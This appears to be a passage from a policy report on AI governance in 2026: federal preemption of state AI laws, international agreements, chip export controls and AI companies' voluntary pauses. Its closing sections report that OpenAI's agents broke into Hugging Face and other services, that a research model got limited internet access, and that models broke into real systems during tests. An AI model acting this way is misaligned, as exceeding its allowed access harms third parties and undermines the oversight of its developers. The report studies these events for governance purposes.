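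No court appears to have ruled on either theory by the end of November 2026. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14, before any ruling. EPIC said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". State rules in Colorado and Utah have therefore weakened or failed amid federal opposition, without a court deciding that the federal government could override them.

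### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate deployment and use. It would also have required large developers to be audited every six months. Both the freeze and the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

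*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two software and technology trade groups among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, among its critics. The leaders of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue". On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the technology industry would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court. One signatory, Fiefia, later told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

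According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into eleven bills. They put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23. The Act dropped the draft's three-year limit and narrowed the subject matter. Section 9(b) would permanently bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.

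The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws the federal act would override. States would lose much of their power to write rules for AI developers, but they could still protect minors, regulate those who use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue developers under the federal act.

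One problem with the wording of Section 9(b) is the word "new", because SB 53 is already in force and a lawyer could argue that its obligations are not new. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California's would probably survive, which is fortunate because the bill contains none. A plain ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, might also survive, but a state could not require developers to get approval before release.

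The ban on state incident reporting also covers AI models of any size, while the federal duty to report covers only models above the bill's computing threshold. States might therefore be unable to require reports about smaller models, even though developers would have no federal duty to report on them. This gap could grow as developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power. The bill would let federal officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

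Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports the bill, defends its narrow coverage. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, he said the bill would cover the handful of companies with the most powerful models and spare start-ups. It is reasonable to spare start-ups costly audits, but that is a poor reason to stop states from asking a small developer to report that it has lost control of a model.

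On November 19, Trahan outlined a version that would make Section 9(b) a floor, leaving in place only state laws that are "more protective." According to Politico's reporting, which Lau and colleagues summarize, she would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might proceed without him.

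LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in September, and Congress had not passed it by early December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that is unfinished when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto by Trump. A floor will therefore probably need support from Republicans who have so far preferred a ceiling.

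### An example: a state that wants more audits

Suppose a state already requires a compliance audit every three months, and a federal act that takes effect in January 2028 requires one a year, as the FRONTIER Act would for large developers. The table shows how many audits a developer would have to undergo over six years.

| Type of preemption | 2028–2030 | 2031–2033 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
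| **Three-year freeze, not renewed** | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| **Floor** | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Under the ceiling, the state's rule has no effect and the developer follows only the federal one. The freeze works the same way until 2031, when the state can enforce its law again and, if the act follows the June draft, the federal requirement expires. Congress could keep renewing the freeze, which would make it a ceiling in practice. Under the floor, the state's stricter schedule applies throughout, and the count is based on the assumption that one audit each year can satisfy both laws.

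More audits are not always better, because few people are qualified to inspect a frontier developer and four inspections a year might occupy staff who could be fixing problems. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have Congress's own auditors report each year on whether there are enough licensed organizations to do the work. If there were too few, a federal ceiling on audit requirements might produce better audits, although Congress could also limit how often states require audits rather than ban state audits.

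A federal floor is harder to apply when a state rule is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. For example, a state might require quarterly audits of documents alone, while federal law requires an annual audit that includes interviews and access to systems. If a judge compares the laws rule by rule, the developer must undergo both audits. A judge who compares each law as a whole might strike down the entire state requirement because its auditors see less.

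Trahan's office had not released the full text by late November, and Broadband Breakfast listed who decides what is "more protective" among the open questions. By default a judge would decide, after a developer had sued or resisted enforcement, and that could take years. Congress could give the decision to the Commerce Department instead. That would be quicker and probably better informed, but it would let an administration hostile to state rules decide which ones stay in force.

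Air pollution law illustrates this danger. California may set stricter emission standards for cars only with a federal waiver. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel several of California's waivers, and Trump signed the measures. For AI, Congress could avoid many disputes by stating in the law that shorter deadlines, more frequent audits and larger fines always count as more protective. Courts would then decide only the less obvious cases.

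### A voluntary accord and the EU's binding powers

While Congress debated preemption, Trump obtained promises directly from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

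A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face bad publicity and perhaps an angry president. Both would matter to companies that want federal contracts and export licenses. But these consequences depend on the president's mood, and he could overlook a violation by a company he favored. The accord therefore has much the same weakness as other non-state governance, even though a head of government signed it.

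The EU has binding powers over many of the same companies. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through an online interface or the model's source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses access or ignores such an order risks a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

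The Commission's powers were only four months old in early December, so there was little enforcement to judge them by. On paper, they are stronger than anything in the accord because a developer cannot opt out of them while it sells in Europe. The Commission's power to examine a model directly is also stronger than the oversight in the FRONTIER Act, which relies mainly on private auditors.

But the EU's powers depend mostly on access to its market. The Commission can keep a model away from European customers, but it cannot shut down a training run in California or stop an American company from using an unreleased model internally. It also has no authority over purely military AI. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover training and internal use by American developers, but only if the secretary of commerce chose to issue them.

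## What an international agreement would have to add

An American emergency order could halt a training run in California but not one in Beijing. How much this limit matters depends on whether a rule governs the use of AI or its development.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think national standards suit deployment well. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, the French still benefit. A large market can also spread its standards abroad. The United States bars airlines that fall short of its safety rules, so foreign airlines have a strong reason to meet them. Officials in like-minded countries can then align their rules without a treaty, as American and European central bankers have done for the capital that banks must hold.

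A country that cuts corners in AI development keeps most of the gain but shares the danger with the whole world. Each government therefore has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly, which can lead to a race to the bottom. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare regulating alone to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring world peace. Mistral, a French developer trying to catch up with American rivals, used a similar argument when it lobbied the EU to relax its rules on general-purpose models.

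A country that is home to several leading developers removes a good deal of danger by regulating them, even if no other country does the same. How much it gives up depends on how close its rivals are. But a government that believes its rivals are close will probably choose weak rules, even if that belief is wrong.

National rules also tend to exempt the government that writes them. Some bans on biological and chemical weapons research allow a government to do it for defensive purposes. The EU AI Act and the American definitions of catastrophe have similar exemptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that Chinese government bodies have published principles for ethical AI while the government used AI to extend domestic surveillance. An agreement that covered only companies would leave these gaps open.

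### Four options for military AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider four arrangements potentially viable for governing military AI. One of them, verified limits on development, comes in two versions.

| Option | How it works | Closest precedent | What someone must monitor | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NPT+** | A few countries keep the technology, agree on norms of use and share benefits with the rest | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Chips and other inputs crossing borders | Members race one another or sell to outsiders |
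| **Verified limits, enforced by countries** | Countries cap development and punish violators themselves | Biological Weapons Convention, a weak match | Large data centers and training runs everywhere | Cheating goes unnoticed, or nobody dares to punish a major power |
| **Verified limits, enforced by an agency** | An international agency can block large training runs | International nuclear and chemical weapons inspections | The same, but with inspectors who can intervene | A major power refuses to let the agency in |
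| **International monopoly** | One international body builds the most powerful AI | Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which failed | The chip supply chain and the body itself | One government captures the body, or a country breaks away |
| **Dominance of one power** | One country gets so far ahead that others stop competing | American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Potential rivals | The leader abuses its power, or others race to replace it |

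### Non-proliferation and norms of use

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check that they comply. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear energy. The recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons and accept much less scrutiny.

An AI version would restrict the most dangerous systems, or the chips needed to build them, to a small group whose members would agree on how they may use military AI. Everyone else would get the economic benefits through online interfaces, without holding the models.

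NPT+ is the easiest option to start because it lets powerful countries keep their advantages. Tracking goods that cross borders is also less intrusive than watching what a country does at home. A single violation does less damage, too; Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good but imperfect record. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty also took constant effort from the major powers, and such effort tends to fade when the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a strict Western system of export controls.

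The bigger doubt about NPT+ is whether the danger from the club's own members would decline. Once a nuclear power could retaliate after a first strike, one more warhead added little to its security, so Washington and Moscow could agree to limit their arsenals. With AI, there may be no point at which further advances stop adding much to a country's security. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe over twenty years, on the invented assumption that each member independently has a 1 percent chance of causing one in the first year.

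| Number of members | Risk stays at 1 percent a year | Risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten** | 87% | 18% |
| **Two** | 33% | 4% |

Having fewer developers is much safer, but ten developers whose risk falls quickly are safer than two whose risk never falls. Limiting their number through NPT+ could therefore be enough if developers learn to build reliable systems and then have little reason to take further risks. If each advance keeps giving them a reason to take dangerous risks, the limit only delays a catastrophe.

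### Limits that others can verify

Verified limits would bind members of the club as well as outsiders. Governments might agree, for example, to cap the computing power used to train any model. If countries enforced the cap themselves, a neutral monitor could report violations but not stop them. A stronger agency could require its permission for every large training run, perhaps by issuing digital keys that the chips would need to work together.

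Inspectors have to catch a violator early enough for someone to act:

time to discover + time to respond < time to break out.

Suppose a forbidden training run takes 120 days, inspectors need 60 days to notice it, and governments need 45 more to agree on a response and carry it out. The response is complete after 105 days, 15 days before the run would end. If the violator uses twice as many chips and finishes in 60 days, the inspectors notice on the day the run ends.

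Simple rules help inspectors discover violations sooner. A ban on all training runs above a certain size is quicker to enforce than a rule that allows medical research but forbids weapons research, because inspectors don't have to work out what a model is for.

The political difficulties are harder to fix. Every government will ask where it would stand if the agreement collapsed, and a country with a large lead would have to give some of it up. Inspection is also a problem because a cyberweapon, unlike a warhead, may be useless once the other side has seen it.

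Cryptography might let a country prove the size of a training run without revealing the model. Before trusting the proof, however, rivals would need to study the device that produced it, and what they learned could help them sabotage the device. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard this as an open research problem. They also warn that a cap could keep many countries level just below it, where each has the most to gain from cheating.

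### An international monopoly or a single dominant power

In 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal considered how to control atomic energy. They concluded that a system relying on inspection offered "no prospect of security". The same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to argue about a country's intentions.

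They proposed an international authority that would control all uranium and thorium, including the mines, and do the dangerous work itself. A country caught mining uranium on its own would then be violating the agreement, whatever it planned to do with the uranium.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Any agreement that asks the leading country to give up its advantage will face the same disagreement about which step comes first.

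For AI, the authority would need to control enough of the advanced chip supply that no one could build powerful AI without it. Its inspectors would only have to check whether anyone else had a large cluster of chips, so they could ask less of governments than inspectors who had to examine each training run. But the authority would be extremely valuable to whoever controlled it, and poorer countries could reasonably doubt that it served them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that several governments could each hold a key that the authority needs for any training run. They also suggest putting its data centers where any major power could destroy them, a crude safeguard that might be more convincing than a cryptographic guarantee.

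Dominance by one country might end a race without an agreement. If the returns to scale in AI are large enough, one country might pull so far ahead that its rivals gave up, and it could then be more careful. However, nothing would bind it to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues think dominance is a fairly likely outcome, but they see no reason to expect the winner to show the restraint that the United States showed while it alone had nuclear weapons. The prospect of dominance also gives every country a reason to race.

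### Whether major powers have ever accepted verified limits

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This finding is their strongest argument against relying on verified limits, although three well-known treaties seem at first to contradict it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans development outright, but its members had a superior substitute in nuclear weapons. British analysts thought germ weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The convention has no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program after signing it.

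The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit, does too. It restricts deployment rather than development, other countries can observe what goes on in orbit, and missiles on the ground could already deliver nuclear weapons.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent for limiting a technology before anyone can make it work well. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a limit on deployment, but it also banned the development of missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to hide its activities. The treaty lasted thirty years, but the defenses of the time worked poorly, and the United States withdrew in 2002, when it thought better ones were within reach.

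Major powers have sometimes admitted inspectors under other treaties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same job in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also allows intrusive inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. Both treaties are still consistent with their narrower argument, because the countries involved had other missiles and other weapons of mass destruction.

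The claim that states accept limits only on weapons for which they have a substitute is hard to test. Since 1945, a nuclear power has had a substitute for almost any other weapon, so nuclear weapons are nearly the only possible counterexample. Washington and Moscow did limit their nuclear arsenals and inspect each other's bases, but only after each had far more warheads than it needed. This very small sample suggests that governments will resist limits on AI as long as they expect a decisive advantage from it. They may be more willing to give up particular uses that their own generals distrust, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.

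### Why chips are the likeliest point of control

AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power. Computing power is the easiest of the three to regulate, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and their supply chain is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce a very large share of those chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal, and American courts might treat some software rules as limits on free speech.

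Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a ledger that would record the movement of every advanced chip from the factory to the data center, backed by tracking hardware and checks on customers. The same ledger could support NPT+, verified limits or an international monopoly, so governments could start building it before they agree on which one they want.

Chip controls get weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would then miss it, so an agreement would need a way to lower its threshold. A violator could also try to evade the controls by training on fewer chips for longer or by spreading the work over several sites.

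Ordinary businesses also want many of the same chips. The more a country outside the club depends on them for its economy, the more compensation it will demand for going without.

### What the H200 and Megaspeed cases show

The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips largely by itself since 2022, and its policy on sales to China has changed with its politics. The Commerce Department had approved large sales to Chinese buyers by May 2026, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

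Bessent had an interest in making American policy look successful. Even so, the H200 record shows two weaknesses in control by one country. The government that holds the chokepoint can decide to sell, and the buyer has a strong incentive to develop a replacement. An agreement among supplier countries would make it harder to sell on impulse, but it could do much less to stop the buyer from developing a replacement.

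Megaspeed, a Singapore company that builds data centers and rents out their computing power, is a test of how well export controls are enforced. Trade records show that it bought more than $4 billion in chips and equipment from Nvidia after March 2023, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. American officials suspect that some of the chips reached unauthorized Chinese buyers. Megaspeed says it takes export law seriously and has hired an American law firm to verify its compliance.

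The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship.

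The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist only in November 2026, about seventeen months after Nvidia's own listing and during a press scandal. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

Experts disagreed about the effect of blacklisting Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, objected that the department had left out a designation covering foreign-made goods, even though Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips. The Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

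A rough calculation shows why delays of this length matter. If each chip costs $40,000 with its supporting equipment, $4 billion buys 100,000 chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, all of them working together would need

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days, to reach the computing threshold in the American frontier laws. Nobody has shown that one Chinese buyer could use all of Megaspeed's chips together. But a single intermediary can handle enough hardware to matter, and this investigation took more than two years to produce a blacklisting.

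The US government says it has charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Since November 19 it has also required licenses for high-end AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies. The new rule also restricts remote access by Chinese companies, because they can rent computing power in Malaysia without bringing a chip into China.

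The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule for the Commerce Department, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and Bessent had publicly faulted the department for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. So even within one country, the agencies were not acting together. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promised to support American enforcement but said his government could not investigate every transaction in the countries where the chips went next, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Scandal*.

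An agreement could add shared customs records, inspections of data centers by the host country's officials, and a requirement that data centers identify who rents their chips. Singapore and Malaysia would have more reason to bear the cost if they got something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips.

### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that a binding agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible under present conditions. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by the London research institute Chatham House, they say that of the two leading countries, the United States sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to its models and training methods. Other countries mostly want access to the technology, and few will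 risk losing it by insisting on strict rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues also doubt that governments have the means to enforce an agreement. In 2023 the UK committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute, which they say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. Governments and experts often disagree about what AI systems can do, and developers hold most of the evidence. They think better summits will not change this, but a crisis might, by making inaction worse than cooperation.

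The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to international safety conventions, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. But Chernobyl is a mixed precedent, because countries agreed on a warning system much faster than they accepted obligations about how they ran their reactors. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted a convention requiring them to warn one another of accidents that could spread across borders. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the power stations themselves until 1994, and it left enforcement to each country.

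Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a crisis. They describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed and warn that the chance for political action after a crisis soon passes. They recommend that governments draft treaty texts and "red lines", give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, build tools for shutting models down, and set up back-channels between officials and between experts. These steps cost little and would be useful even if the crisis never came.

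Relying on a crisis is risky because the first one may be too large to recover from. It may also come too late for a bargain, since countries, like companies, are most willing to accept limits while they are unsure who will win. If one country is already far ahead when the crisis strikes, there might be the will to act, but that country might no longer have a reason to share control.

Two precedents offer some support for starting with a few countries before a crisis. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union led to the NPT, which now has about 190 members. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began with the G7 countries and now has 40 members. A club of the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could control exports without China's consent. But it could not limit China's own training runs, so it would be a better start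 for NPT+ than for verified limits. Countries could also certify one another's rules for civilian AI, though this would not cover their armed forces.

The superpowers negotiated the NPT after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, which makes the Cold War example less reassuring. Wilkinson and colleagues may be right that governments need a fright, but the crisis shows that a near miss can frighten them enough to negotiate.

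### The US-China and UN talks

After a White House summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent said future talks could cover autonomous systems that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

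In November he added that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). But by November 17 neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By the end of the month, there seem to have been no reports that the formal November round took place.

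Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi only as calling for AI to remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two governments did not put the military agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

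If both governments hold to it, this is a norm of use between leading military powers, which is one component of NPT+. It does not define a "major" action or provide any means of verification. It also would not address a dangerous model in a laboratory, because it covers only the military use of AI, not its development.

The incident channel is more practical, but it depends on national law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents justify a warning. The United States has no such federal requirement, and the state laws would not have covered the breakouts of July 2026. If a similar breakout had reached a Chinese company's systems and OpenAI had kept quiet, Washington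 might not have known to warn Beijing. The incident reports in the FRONTIER Act would therefore support an international agreement as well as national rules.

McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. American policy supports this view. At a regional summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also said the technology needed careful watching.

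China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to assess the evidence on risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. Neither can order a country or a company to do anything. Wilkinson and colleagues say the UN usually decides by consensus, which tends to weaken its texts until every government can accept them.

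The panel could still help reduce disagreement over basic facts, because governments that do not trust each other's experts might accept findings from a group that includes their own. For the most dangerous systems, however, the panel will need test results that companies now keep private, and only national governments can force companies to share them.

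## What AI companies did when restraint was costly

Until a government compels it, a frontier developer decides for itself when to hold back and how much to tell outsiders. Google and Anthropic each publicly promised restraint and later dropped the promise, citing competition. In the second half of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work though no law required it.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

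In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone video. Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, although internal emails later showed that colleagues expected it to grow much larger. Google's parent company took in about $137 billion that year, so $9 million was about 35 minutes of revenue. Losing AI researchers, who were scarce and could easily find other jobs, would have hurt Google more than losing the contract.

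Google made its promise in a set of principles published in June 2018. Emery-Xu and colleagues write only that Google did this "seemingly in response" to the protest, but the timing strongly suggests that the protest played some part.

Keeping the promise became more expensive as armies bought more AI and Google's rivals took the work. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, defended the new principles by arguing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should win it.

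Employees could partly check whether Google kept its promise, because they knew what they were building, but outsiders could not inspect a classified contract. Nobody could stop Google from deleting the promise from its website. Staff pressure succeeded when the contract was small, and the promise then lasted for more than six years, which is a respectable record for a peer sanction. Google dropped it when the market for military AI was becoming large enough to matter to the company.

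### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

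The old promise was weaker than it sounded because Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The policy was public, so outsiders noticed the change immediately, but they could not prevent it. As far as anyone outside the company knows, Anthropic dropped the promise without ever having had to pause training under it.

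In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. The offer, like other public support for a joint slowdown, is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if its rivals agreed.

The change of policy was also a poor predictor of what Anthropic did next. The company paused some of its training within six months of deleting its promise to pause.

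### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House, starting in 2023. The scores were based on a detailed rubric and counted only what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only about 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

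A zero in this study means that a company published no evidence of keeping the commitment. The company may have guarded its model weights well without saying so. But for anyone who wants to rely on voluntary commitments, missing evidence is nearly as bad as a broken commitment, because peers cannot punish violations they cannot see.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost rated each on six standards, including accountability and whether outsiders can correct or halt the system, using a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". The voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design of the six. One person made all 36 ratings, and Rost acknowledges that another analyst might disagree about the borderline ones.

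Neither method can show what a company does when keeping a promise would mean losing a lead. The events of 2026 are better evidence of that.

### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

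OpenAI reacted quickly once it knew. On July 20 it shut down a service it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

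A victim therefore discovered and announced the problem before the developer did. This is a serious weakness of relying on a company's own judgment, because a company cannot decide to stop something it has not noticed.

### What stopped, and for how long

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The table shows the main work that OpenAI and Anthropic held back after the breach.

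| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face breach | August 18 |
| **OpenAI** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The breach, and signs that its next model was dangerously good at hacking | August 18 |
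| **OpenAI** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | A research model got limited internet access | Late September; restart announced October 23 |
| **OpenAI** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, though a successor came out seven weeks later | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | September 28 |
| **Anthropic** | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Its models had broken into real systems during tests | August 31 |
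| **Anthropic** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment | October 26 to investors; November 30 in an essay |

OpenAI's two general pauses in training add up to 25 days, a little under a fifth of the time between July 20 and December 1. That is a significant interruption in an industry where weeks matter, although OpenAI continued some research during the August pause and kept selling the models it had already released.

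### OpenAI's restraint

OpenAI had committed to "slowing or stopping" work on systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard, but the commitment let the company decide what counted as sufficient.

OpenAI has not said how much money the pauses cost. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and reports that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Because this expense is continuing, it may show more about the company's priorities than a two-week pause does.

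OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model only briefly. On August 7 it announced that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the new safeguards good enough for release, which began two days later. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether OpenAI did four weeks of excellent engineering or set itself an easy standard, because the company wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

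OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company confirmed on September 28 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, mainly because it was not good enough at staying within the limits of its task. OpenAI had praised the original Astra for this quality four weeks earlier, so the admission must have been embarrassing. The company declined to sell the model because of its own test results, without any reports that the model had harmed an outsider.

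OpenAI still gave up little. It could keep selling the original Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model that OpenAI rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). So the company's restraint changed the timing and the safeguards but not the direction of its work.

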